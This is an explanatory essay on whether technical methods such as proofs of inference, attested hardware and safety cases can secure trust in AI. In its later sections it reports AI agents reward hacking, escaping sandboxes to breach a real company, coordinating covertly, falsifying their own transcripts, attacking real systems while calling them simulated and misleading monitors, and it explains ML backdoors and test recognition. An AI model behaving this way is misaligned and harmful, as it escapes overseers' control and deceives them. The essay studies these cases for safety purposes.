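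Inference means running a trained model, and a *proof of inference* shows which model produced an answer. The provider could prove this by publishing the model's weights and letting everyone repeat the calculation, but most leading developers keep their weights secret, and few users own the hardware to do so. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that avoids both problems. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

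A provider commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights. Finding different weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the provider can't switch models later without detection. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that making this commitment takes about 39 minutes and that it then serves for about 16 million requests.

The second step is to prove each answer. The model computes an answer from its weights and the user's words through a very long series of additions and multiplications. The provider encodes a record of the whole calculation so that a single false step would spoil much of the record. The user's computer then needs to check only a few randomly chosen places, because a false record would almost certainly fail at one of them. The provider has to fix the record before it can know which places will be checked. It also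 mixes random numbers into the record so that the checked places reveal nothing about the weights. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a zkSNARK, where "zk" stands for "zero knowledge".

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures from Anthropic's test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly published model with 400 billion weights. On one high-end AI chip, the system can prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest FlashProve can handle, is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Because the code and weights are public, outsiders can repeat these measurements.

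Proving an answer takes the provider 72 to 94 times as much computing on AI chips as producing it. That is a lot, but earlier methods were far slower. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), published in February, still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve can do the same in about a minute.

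A provider might not have to prove every answer. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied, so users or a regulator could demand proofs for a random sample. If they picked one answer in a thousand, the proofs would add less than a tenth to the cost of running the model. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million answers would then have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of escaping detection.

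FlashProve itself might not work as described. Claude helped to build it, and Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the main security properties, including that a false claim won't pass. They also wrote a slow checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that creates the proofs has not been formally verified. This is less worrying for users, because a sound checker would still reject a false proof, although an error in that program might leak the weights or produce proofs that fail.

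FlashProve would let the patient check that test results are about the model that answered her. Independent researchers could publish their results along with the fingerprint of the model they tested. An app on the patient's phone could then check that her answer came from a model with the same fingerprint. The proof wouldn't show that the answer was right.

### Attested hardware

Attested hardware makes it easier to find out what a server is running. When the server starts, a security chip measures each piece of software as it loads and combines the measurements into a single fingerprint. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that it never releases. Anyone who knows what the fingerprint should be can check this signed statement, which is called an attestation.

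Engineers can then make decryption depend on the check. In the design described in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, one server decrypts each user's question, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again. On the server that runs the model, the question and the model's weights stay encrypted until a small program called the loader needs them. A separate server holds the keys and releases them only if the attestation shows that the machine is running the approved loader with its debugging features turned off. Engineers can change the other software on the server that runs the model as often as they like, because it has no access to the decrypted data. Keeping the loader small also makes it easier to review, and perhaps eventually to verify formally.

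Ordinary attestation covers the software a machine starts with, but verifying a large model's weights takes an extra step. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on attested hardware, publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and ties it to the server, so a customer's own software can check the weights at every request.

Because the model runs normally, attestation avoids the enormous extra computation of a proof of inference. It is also available now, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. But users have to rely on the chip's manufacturer, on whoever decides which software is approved, and on whoever guards the building, since attestation doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks. In Anthropic's design, the server with the keys makes the final decision, but the company is exploring versions in which outside parties check the code and run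 their own key servers.

### Safety cases

Each of these methods helps answer a different question, so someone has to combine the answers. One way to do this is to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of dangerous systems should have to make such a case, instead of leaving critics to find the dangers. They want it to include numbers, so that society can set a limit on how often harm of a given size may occur.

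A safety case for the patient's chatbot might set out to show that fewer than one in a million answers about doses are dangerous. Testing the service as a whole would take three million clean trials. But suppose that a filter screens every answer before the patient sees it. The developer could then argue as follows:

1. The model answered 3,000 questions about doses without a dangerous answer, so it fails less than once in a thousand times.
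2. The filter caught all of 3,000 dangerous answers written to test it, so it misses fewer than one in a thousand.
3. The model and the filter fail independently. A dangerous answer therefore gets through less than once in a million times.
4. A computer-checked proof shows that no input can crash the filter.
5. A proof of inference shows that the tested model gave the answer, and an attestation shows that the tested filter was running.

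With 6,000 trials, the developer has reached a bound that would otherwise take three million. The confidence is slightly lower, at about 90%, because either of the first two steps could be wrong. The bound depends most on step 3, which is also the easiest step to doubt. If the developer trained the filter on the same data as the model, both might fail on the same rare drug interaction. A critic who reads the safety case can see this and ask for evidence about that step, which is harder when a developer only announces that its product is safe.

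Other safety cases rest on what a model can't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, cites a template for arguing that a model lacks the skill to help with serious cyberattacks. Such a case doesn't require proof that the model is well behaved, but it no longer holds once the model gains that skill.

### Making trust unnecessary

Some supporters of engineering would rather do without the public's trust than earn it. Lagrange, a company that builds proofs of inference, complains that users have to believe what institutions tell them about AI, and wants to replace their assurances with cryptographic guarantees. Lagrange has a product to sell, but companies without one could make the same argument. Anthropic hopes to make its users' trust "cryptographically guaranteed", though O'Neill would say that people with such a guarantee no longer need to trust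 anyone.

There are good reasons to want engineering to secure trust on its own. A billion people can't get to know a company well enough to judge its motives, and a company that deserves trust today may have new owners next year. Trust is also hardest to establish where the stakes are highest, between rival companies or rival governments. If several of them agreed to slow down the development of new models, none would want to take the others' word for it. One use Razzaq lists for FlashProve is that it would let regulators confirm that chips are serving existing models. Chips that spend all their time producing provable answers can't also be training a new model in secret.

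To apply the test of replacing the developer, suppose a dishonest company buys the patient's chatbot overnight. If it leaves the model and filter alone, the evidence for them is as good as before. If it swaps the model for a cheaper one, the proofs fail and her app can refuse to show the answer. She might lose a useful service, but the company couldn't pass off the cheaper model as the one the researchers tested.

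By December 2026 this was still mostly a plan. Anthropic itself called FlashProve "intermediate progress", and the system's 1,024-token limit is too short for a long conversation about someone's medical history. But the plan can succeed one claim at a time. For short exchanges, at least, a provider willing to pay for the computing can now prove to users which model they are talking to.

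## Why do technical guarantees run out?

People who doubt the engineering thesis think that these methods leave gaps which engineers can't fully close. Their argument makes five claims:

1. A proof holds only relative to a specification and a model of the world, and people choose both.
2. Engineers check software with other software, which someone may have compromised.
3. Whoever trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no practical examination will find.
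4. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
5. The developer can change the system after the tests are over.

They conclude that trust in AI systems must rest on how developers behave. Engineers have a reply to each claim, though some replies are much better than others.

### The specification gap

A developer that wants to prove its chatbot gives safe advice about an epilepsy drug must first specify what "safe" means. It might start by requiring that the chatbot never recommend more than the licensed maximum dose. But a chatbot that told every patient to stop taking the drug would meet this requirement, and stopping suddenly can bring on seizures. The developer could add a minimum dose, but then the chatbot would contradict a doctor who is properly weaning a patient off the drug. Each correction takes medical judgement, whereas a proof checker can confirm only that the system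 meets the specification as written.

AI systems sometimes find such gaps themselves. In one common kind of training, a model earns a reward for scoring well on tasks, so the scoring rule works as a specification. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example of what researchers call reward hacking. An agent, which is a model that takes actions on a computer, was given the task of recreating a software package. It used an unknown weakness in the testing interface to get the original package, copied it into its submission, and received a high reward.

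A proof's model of the world can also be wrong. Anthropic's proofs that programs won't crash assume a mathematical description of the processor, so they don't cover a faulty chip. A proof about medical advice would have to assume much more, including what patients do after reading the advice.

An engineer can reply that some specifications need very little judgement. Hardly anyone would dispute that a program shouldn't crash. For harder cases, the developer doesn't have to choose the specification alone. Doctors, patients and regulators could write and publish it. A critic who noticed the problem about stopping the drug could then point to the line that needed changing.

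Under this reply, someone other than the developer still has to make the judgement. The reply also works best for narrow systems. Nobody has written a specification of what counts as a good answer from a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

### Compromised tools

A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how two changes to a compiler could plant a flaw that does not appear in any source code.

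The first change made the compiler add a secret password whenever it translated Unix's login program. The password would let Thompson log in as any user. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the trick.

The second change hid the first. A compiler is itself a program, and an existing compiler translates its source code. Thompson made his compiler recognise when it was translating a compiler and insert both changes into the result. He could then delete them from the source code, and the altered compiler would still insert them into every new compiler it built from that clean source.

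Thompson drew the moral that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in any program that handles other programs, and even in a chip's lowest-level code, where it would be almost impossible to detect. His lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

For two decades people generally presumed that nothing could counter this attack, according to Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In 2005 David Wheeler published a practical way to detect it. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* uses a second compiler, from a different source, to check the suspect one:

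1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler, which should behave as the source code says.
2. Translate the same source code again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler came from that source code, and translation always gives the same output for the same input, the two will be identical. A hidden change in the suspect compiler would make them differ, unless the second compiler contained a matching change.

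Wheeler called his 2009 dissertation on the method *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In a 2013 discussion on the Linux news site LWN, *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"*, a reader objected to the word "Fully". The method needs a trustworthy compiler to start from, so people must still build the whole system themselves or trust whoever supplied the rest. The reader is right, but the method greatly reduces how much trust people need. They no longer have to trust any particular supplier, only that two unrelated suppliers haven't planted the same flaw, and they can repeat the check with a third compiler if they doubt it. For ordinary software, an engineer can reasonably accept the remaining risk.

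AI models are much harder to check this way. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program. A second company would have to repeat the whole training at enormous cost, and would almost certainly end up with different weights even if nobody had cheated. Outsiders therefore have to look for flaws in the finished model.

### Flaws that no examination will find

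Even a thorough examination of the finished model may miss a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control the model's output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants tiny changes to their forms, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantee approval. The model would do as well on the bank's tests as one without a backdoor.

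Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors are possible in two situations:

- If examiners can only put questions to the model, the trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. No efficient method will find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of the internet's security already does.
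- If examiners can also see the weights and the training data, the trainer can still add a backdoor to certain simple networks, and no efficient method can distinguish the result from an honest model. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that the procedure uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for computers to solve.

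A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Let A be the chance that an efficient examination raises the alarm about a backdoored model, and B the chance that it raises the alarm about an honest one. The theorem implies that

|A − B| ≈ 0

and the difference shrinks extremely fast as the trainer lengthens the secret key. An examination that caught 90% of backdoored models would also accuse about 90% of honest ones.

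These results don't directly cover chatbots. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the full-access version applies only to networks with one hidden layer. They also report that, in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key could manipulate the model better than the trainer could with the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues then prove a stronger result for some deeper networks, where even an examiner with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether there is a backdoor. The key lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The networks behind chatbots don't meet these conditions. Earlier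 researchers extended the 2022 theorem to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues judge those constructions far from practical.

The filter that screens a chatbot's answers is a classifier. A corrupt supplier could in principle build one that catches all 3,000 dangerous answers in a test but still lets through any answer that contains a secret pattern.

Engineers have tried three ways around the problem. One is to show that some backdoors can't stay hidden. Attackers often plant a backdoor by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can plant the backdoor only through those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. This works because enough examples to teach the rule to the attacked model are also enough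 to teach it to a model of the defender's own. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated reconstruction. The result helps a developer whose data an outsider has contaminated, but it doesn't protect the public from the developer, who also controls the weights and the random numbers.

Another is to remove backdoors without finding them, much as people wash their hands without looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program that should add and subtract, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. If all three answers are right, the total is right too, because

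(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

At least one of the three answers will be wrong in at most about 45% of attempts, so most attempts give the right total, and the most common total over many attempts is almost certainly correct. Someone who corrupted the program's answer to x + y in particular would gain nothing, because the user never asks the program for that sum.

The method depends on the structure of addition. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend it to other tasks whose true answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions. But no one knows how to split a question about an epilepsy drug into random questions and combine the answers.

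Finally, outsiders could oversee the training. The 2022 paper suggests that the trainer could prove it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that other parties helped generate. This would cost considerably more than training alone. It also suits a customer who designs the procedure and only rents the computers, but frontier developers design their own. To rule out a backdoor, outsiders would need to take part before and during training, and the developer would have to let them.

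### Models that recognise tests

The rule that n clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/n assumes that a model treats test questions like real ones. Suppose instead that it recognises a share r of the test questions as tests, and answers all of those safely, whatever it would have told a real patient. Only the other (1 − r)n trials tell us anything about real patients, so the limit rises to

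3 / ((1 − r)n)

After 3,000 clean trials, a developer would normally claim a failure rate below one in a thousand. If the model recognised 90% of the questions, the trials would only support a claim of one in a hundred, and if it recognised all of them, they would support no claim about real patients. Testers don't usually know what share of the questions the model recognised.

The risk that a model behaves better in tests than in real use is probably not negligible. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

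Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In 2026 Anthropic learned that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that were meant to be simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simulation based on the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that the situation was in some way fake.

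The models were right that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better in reality. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation. This makes it hard to tell from the simulation how dangerous any of these models would be in use.

The best engineering reply is to test models in real use. With users' permission, a developer could grade a random sample of real conversations. These contain no signs of a test, so the usual statistics apply again. But a patient may already have followed bad advice by the time anyone grades it. Before release, testers can replay real conversations, or search a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Proofs about a filter don't depend on tests resembling real use, because they cover every input. Engineers can probably narrow the gap between how models behave in tests and in use, but Anthropic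 still calls building representative tests an open research problem.

### Changes after release

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's hidden instructions early that morning without authorisation. A test of the underlying model from the day before would still have been accurate, but users could have learned little from it about what Grok would now say. xAI promised to publish the instructions, to prevent staff from changing them without review, and to have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

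Instructions and surrounding software can greatly affect a model's safety. In one hacking test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but a developer could undo much of the improvement by changing the instructions or software, without changing the weights.

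The best reply from engineers is that a developer could publish a fingerprint of the instructions and filters as well as the weights, and an app could reject answers from any other combination. With such a system, users' apps would have detected the change to Grok immediately.

Some sudden changes are good, though. If a chatbot turns out to give dangerous advice about a drug, the developer should correct it immediately. An app that blocked every new version would block the correction too. The fingerprint would show that the instructions had changed, but not whether the change was an improvement, so someone has to decide which changes to allow.

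### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access. They combined several previously unknown flaws to escape through a server meant for installing software and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

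OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test calculated their scores, so that they could cheat. The agents could already produce the correct answers, but wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had reached those answers.

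OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among these. The test had a specification gap because some of the 198 were impossible, so an agent that kept trying to complete its task had no legitimate way to do so. OpenAI had tested the sandbox but hadn't found the flaws that the agents used.

People's decisions mattered at least as much as the flaws. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant those findings were, and the tests resumed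 after engineers rebuilt the server.

The incident also affected the evidence available to investigators. Agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found signs that they had succeeded in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications it found were small trials, but it couldn't rule out better ones. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. For some of this work they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Thompson had warned about this kind of problem, and Wheeler's remedy would be to repeat the analysis with a model from an unrelated developer.

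### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, and Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Anthropic had searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

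All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but someone had made a simple configuration mistake that left the system connected, removing the technical boundary. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In one case, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

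Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models hadn't revealed behaviour this serious. Anthropic had also made two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training to accept that some tasks can't be done. Employees found the version without this training much easier to work with, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

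When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of a model and its monitor assumes they fail independently, but here the model's mistake caused the monitor's.

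Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. By September Anthropic thought Claude had explained away considerable evidence that the targets were real. It also thought it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident should not be dismissed as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere.

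### Never, or not yet?

These incidents don't show that engineering can never be enough, because better engineering could have helped. An automatic check could have found the internet connection before Anthropic's exercises began, and Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably catch this behaviour. But OpenAI already had monitors that it wasn't using. A safeguard works only where a developer decides to apply it, and the public couldn't check these tests because they took place inside companies. A patient can use a proof of inference to verify which model answered her, but not whether the developer is monitoring its unreleased models.

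The specification gap is permanent, since no proof can establish that its own specification is the right one. Someone will always have to judge that. This supports the conduct thesis less than it first seems to, because that person doesn't have to work for the developer, just as lift manufacturers don't decide on their own what counts as a safe lift.

Hidden backdoors are a better argument for the conduct thesis. Proofs of inference protect the patient if a dishonest company buys her chatbot and tries to swap the model. But suppose the company that trained the model was dishonest. The test results could be the same, and the proofs would correctly show that the tested model was answering her. She would still have good reason to be less confident, so some of her earlier confidence must have rested on the honesty of whoever trained it.

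It is uncertain how much this should worry her. Nobody has shown that a practical backdoor of this kind could escape an examiner with full access to a model like hers. But without the developer's permission, most outsiders can only put questions to a closed model, and the 2022 theorem is most general for that kind of access.

Engineering without any human judgement can never be enough to secure trust in AI systems, though few engineers claim that it could be. But none of these arguments rules out securing trust through engineering that doesn't depend on the developer's good conduct. A hospital may already be close to this if it uses a tumour detector that independent researchers trained and tested and that hasn't changed since. For a closed general chatbot, outsiders would have to help write the specification, oversee the training, sample real conversations and approve changes. As of December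 2026, they can do very little of this unless the developer lets them.

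## When does a developer's restraint count as evidence?

As long as outsiders need a developer's permission to examine its work, they have to judge the developer partly by how it behaves. A company's voluntary decision not to build, release or sell something can be hard to interpret. It looks like especially good evidence because it suggests that the company cares about more than money, but companies also hold products back because the products aren't ready, because computing power is short, or because withholding them attracts publicity. Economists developed signalling theory to work out when an act like this reveals something about whoever performs it.

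### Signals a careless developer won't copy

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers, who can't see directly how capable an applicant is, can learn something from her qualifications if less capable people find them harder to earn. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-ups, points out that AI has made many such signals much easier to produce. A well-written job application used to take knowledge and effort, and so did a well-written safety policy.

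Suppose a developer has built a model that might be dangerous. Holding it back would cost any developer 15 in lost sales (the numbers are invented, and the unit doesn't matter). A careful developer also values avoiding the harm the model could do at 9, so its net loss is 6. A careless developer loses the full 15. A developer that the public believes to be careful gains 10, because customers, recruits and regulators treat it better.

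| Situation | Careful developer | Careless developer | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint earns only belief | 10 − 6 = 4, so it holds back | 10 − 15 = −5, so it releases | Which developer is careful |
| Restraint also earns 12 in business | 10 + 12 − 6 = 16, so it holds back | 10 + 12 − 15 = 7, so it holds back | Nothing |
| A race adds 5 to each cost | 10 − 11 = −1, so it releases | 10 − 20 = −10, so it releases | Nothing |

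When the only reward for restraint is being believed, the public can tell the two developers apart because the benefit of 10 is more than restraint costs the trustworthy developer and less than it costs the untrustworthy one. This makes restraint a *costly signal*, an act that an untrustworthy party would lose more than it gained by imitating.

Restraint stops being a signal if it also earns either developer 12 in business, perhaps because a few large customers will pay well for private access, since the careless developer would then hold back too. The table slightly overstates the careless developer's gain, because a public that had learned nothing wouldn't give it the full 10. But if people thought from the start that a developer was as likely to be careful as careless, and rewarded it with 5, the careless developer would still gain 5 + 12 − 15 = 2 by holding back.

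Competition can weaken the evidence in the opposite way. In a race, a delay hurts a developer more because rivals use the time to win customers and staff. If even a careful developer couldn't hold back, releasing a model doesn't show that a developer is careless. Restraint is rarer in a race, but it is better evidence, since only a developer that cared unusually strongly about the harm would find it worthwhile.

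Some signals work because they are hard to fake, regardless of how much the sender sacrifices. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses the gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator. The leap takes energy, but it also requires the speed and agility that a gazelle needs to escape, so a weak animal can't easily copy it. By contrast, any company can adopt ethical principles, so adopting them may reveal nothing about how the company will behave.

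### *Decoding Intentions*

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it doesn't keep its word. They sort the costs into four kinds:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment, for example to test models, so that breaking it would damage the sender's reputation.
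- *Sunk costs* are priced in from the start, like the cost of building a large testing facility.
- *Installment costs* fall due in the future, as when a developer agrees to continuing checks on its systems or on how it uses its chips.
- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. An investment in models that are easier to interpret might pay for itself later.

These categories describe when the sender pays, but a signal also has to cost a careless developer more than a careful one. A testing facility costs the same whoever builds it, but it can still be a useful signal because a developer that intends to act on the results gets more value from it.

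The brief has case studies on military AI, on governments' promises to develop AI democratically, and on how companies release language models. In the last, Imbrie and colleagues compare decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, and so gave up possible revenue. Imbrie and colleagues count this delay as an installment cost and think it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had little to gain by praising a rival.

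Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is a fairly good signal of restraint. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Claude in March 2023, and in those months OpenAI won a huge public following that Anthropic might have shared. But outsiders had limited ways to check how ready Claude was, and the delay soon stopped predicting Anthropic's behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it believed was noticeably ahead of everyone else's models.

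*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why such signals go out of date. The paper is about whether the United States could convince its rivals that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both reasons also apply to companies. First, power can shift. A government with bad intentions could behave well until AI made it dominant, then break its promises because the gains would far outweigh the damage to its reputation. Second, the people in charge can change, and so can their aims. A developer's past restraint is therefore better evidence about a similar decision next month than about what it would do in ten years with new owners and a much more powerful model.

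### Models held back

OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it had built GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to publish in full. It released the model in stages over the rest of the year. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentator's blog post, attributes the decision to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the researchers who built the model.

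OpenAI gave up very little by delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model. It had no product based on GPT-2, so it lost no sales, and its warning about the model's dangers drew a lot of attention to its research. Anyone could see that OpenAI was withholding the full model, but outsiders couldn't test how dangerous it was until they had it. The staged release may have been a sensible way to learn about a new risk, but a careless laboratory could easily have done the same.

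Anthropic gave up more in 2026. On 7 April, according to *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release to the public. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic thought a broad release would be irresponsible. Instead, it gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models. The partners could check for themselves whether the model was as capable as Anthropic said.

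The public soon got a successor. By 10 June Anthropic had published a system card for two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce had restricted both models and lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Anthropic deserves no credit for government restrictions, because a careless developer would also have had to obey them.

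Limited release also had advantages for Anthropic. The company could build close relationships with important customers, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell was memorable advertising for the models it did sell. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. Even a careless developer might have hesitated to sell the model openly, for fear of lawsuits if someone used it to attack a hospital. So the decision is probably better evidence than GPT-2's staged release, but much weaker than it would be if lost sales had been Anthropic's only commercial consideration.

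The June system card included a more doubtful kind of restraint, the hidden limit on Claude's help with frontier model development that provoked an outcry. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic added that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. The restriction may well have been good for safety, but it hindered Anthropic's rivals, and the company gave up little business that its terms allowed.

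A developer may leave a model unreleased for reasons other than restraint. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was stronger than the ones on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic could easily have presented not releasing Model 2 as a sacrifice, so its plain explanation counts slightly in its favour.

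### OpenAI's pauses

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The pause, planned for two weeks, covered some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, OpenAI no longer let its frontier training runs connect to the live internet.

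OpenAI gave up about 11 days of work on its best models in the second pause, a real sacrifice because rivals were close behind and gained whatever time it lost. But both pauses followed a failure, and even a careless developer would have wanted to know how its model had escaped. The public can't tell from the pauses alone whether OpenAI acted out of concern for others or to protect itself. The public also had to take OpenAI's word for how much work had stopped.

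The pauses may also have required less sacrifice than they seemed to. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Around the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Chips that aren't training a new model might be able to serve paying customers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage would have given even a careless developer a reason to pause.

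OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because it came before release rather than after an escape. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the model because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it would also do things nobody had authorised. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI was giving up a selling point as well as time. However, the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump, when a reputation for caution would have been useful.

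### The Pentagon dispute

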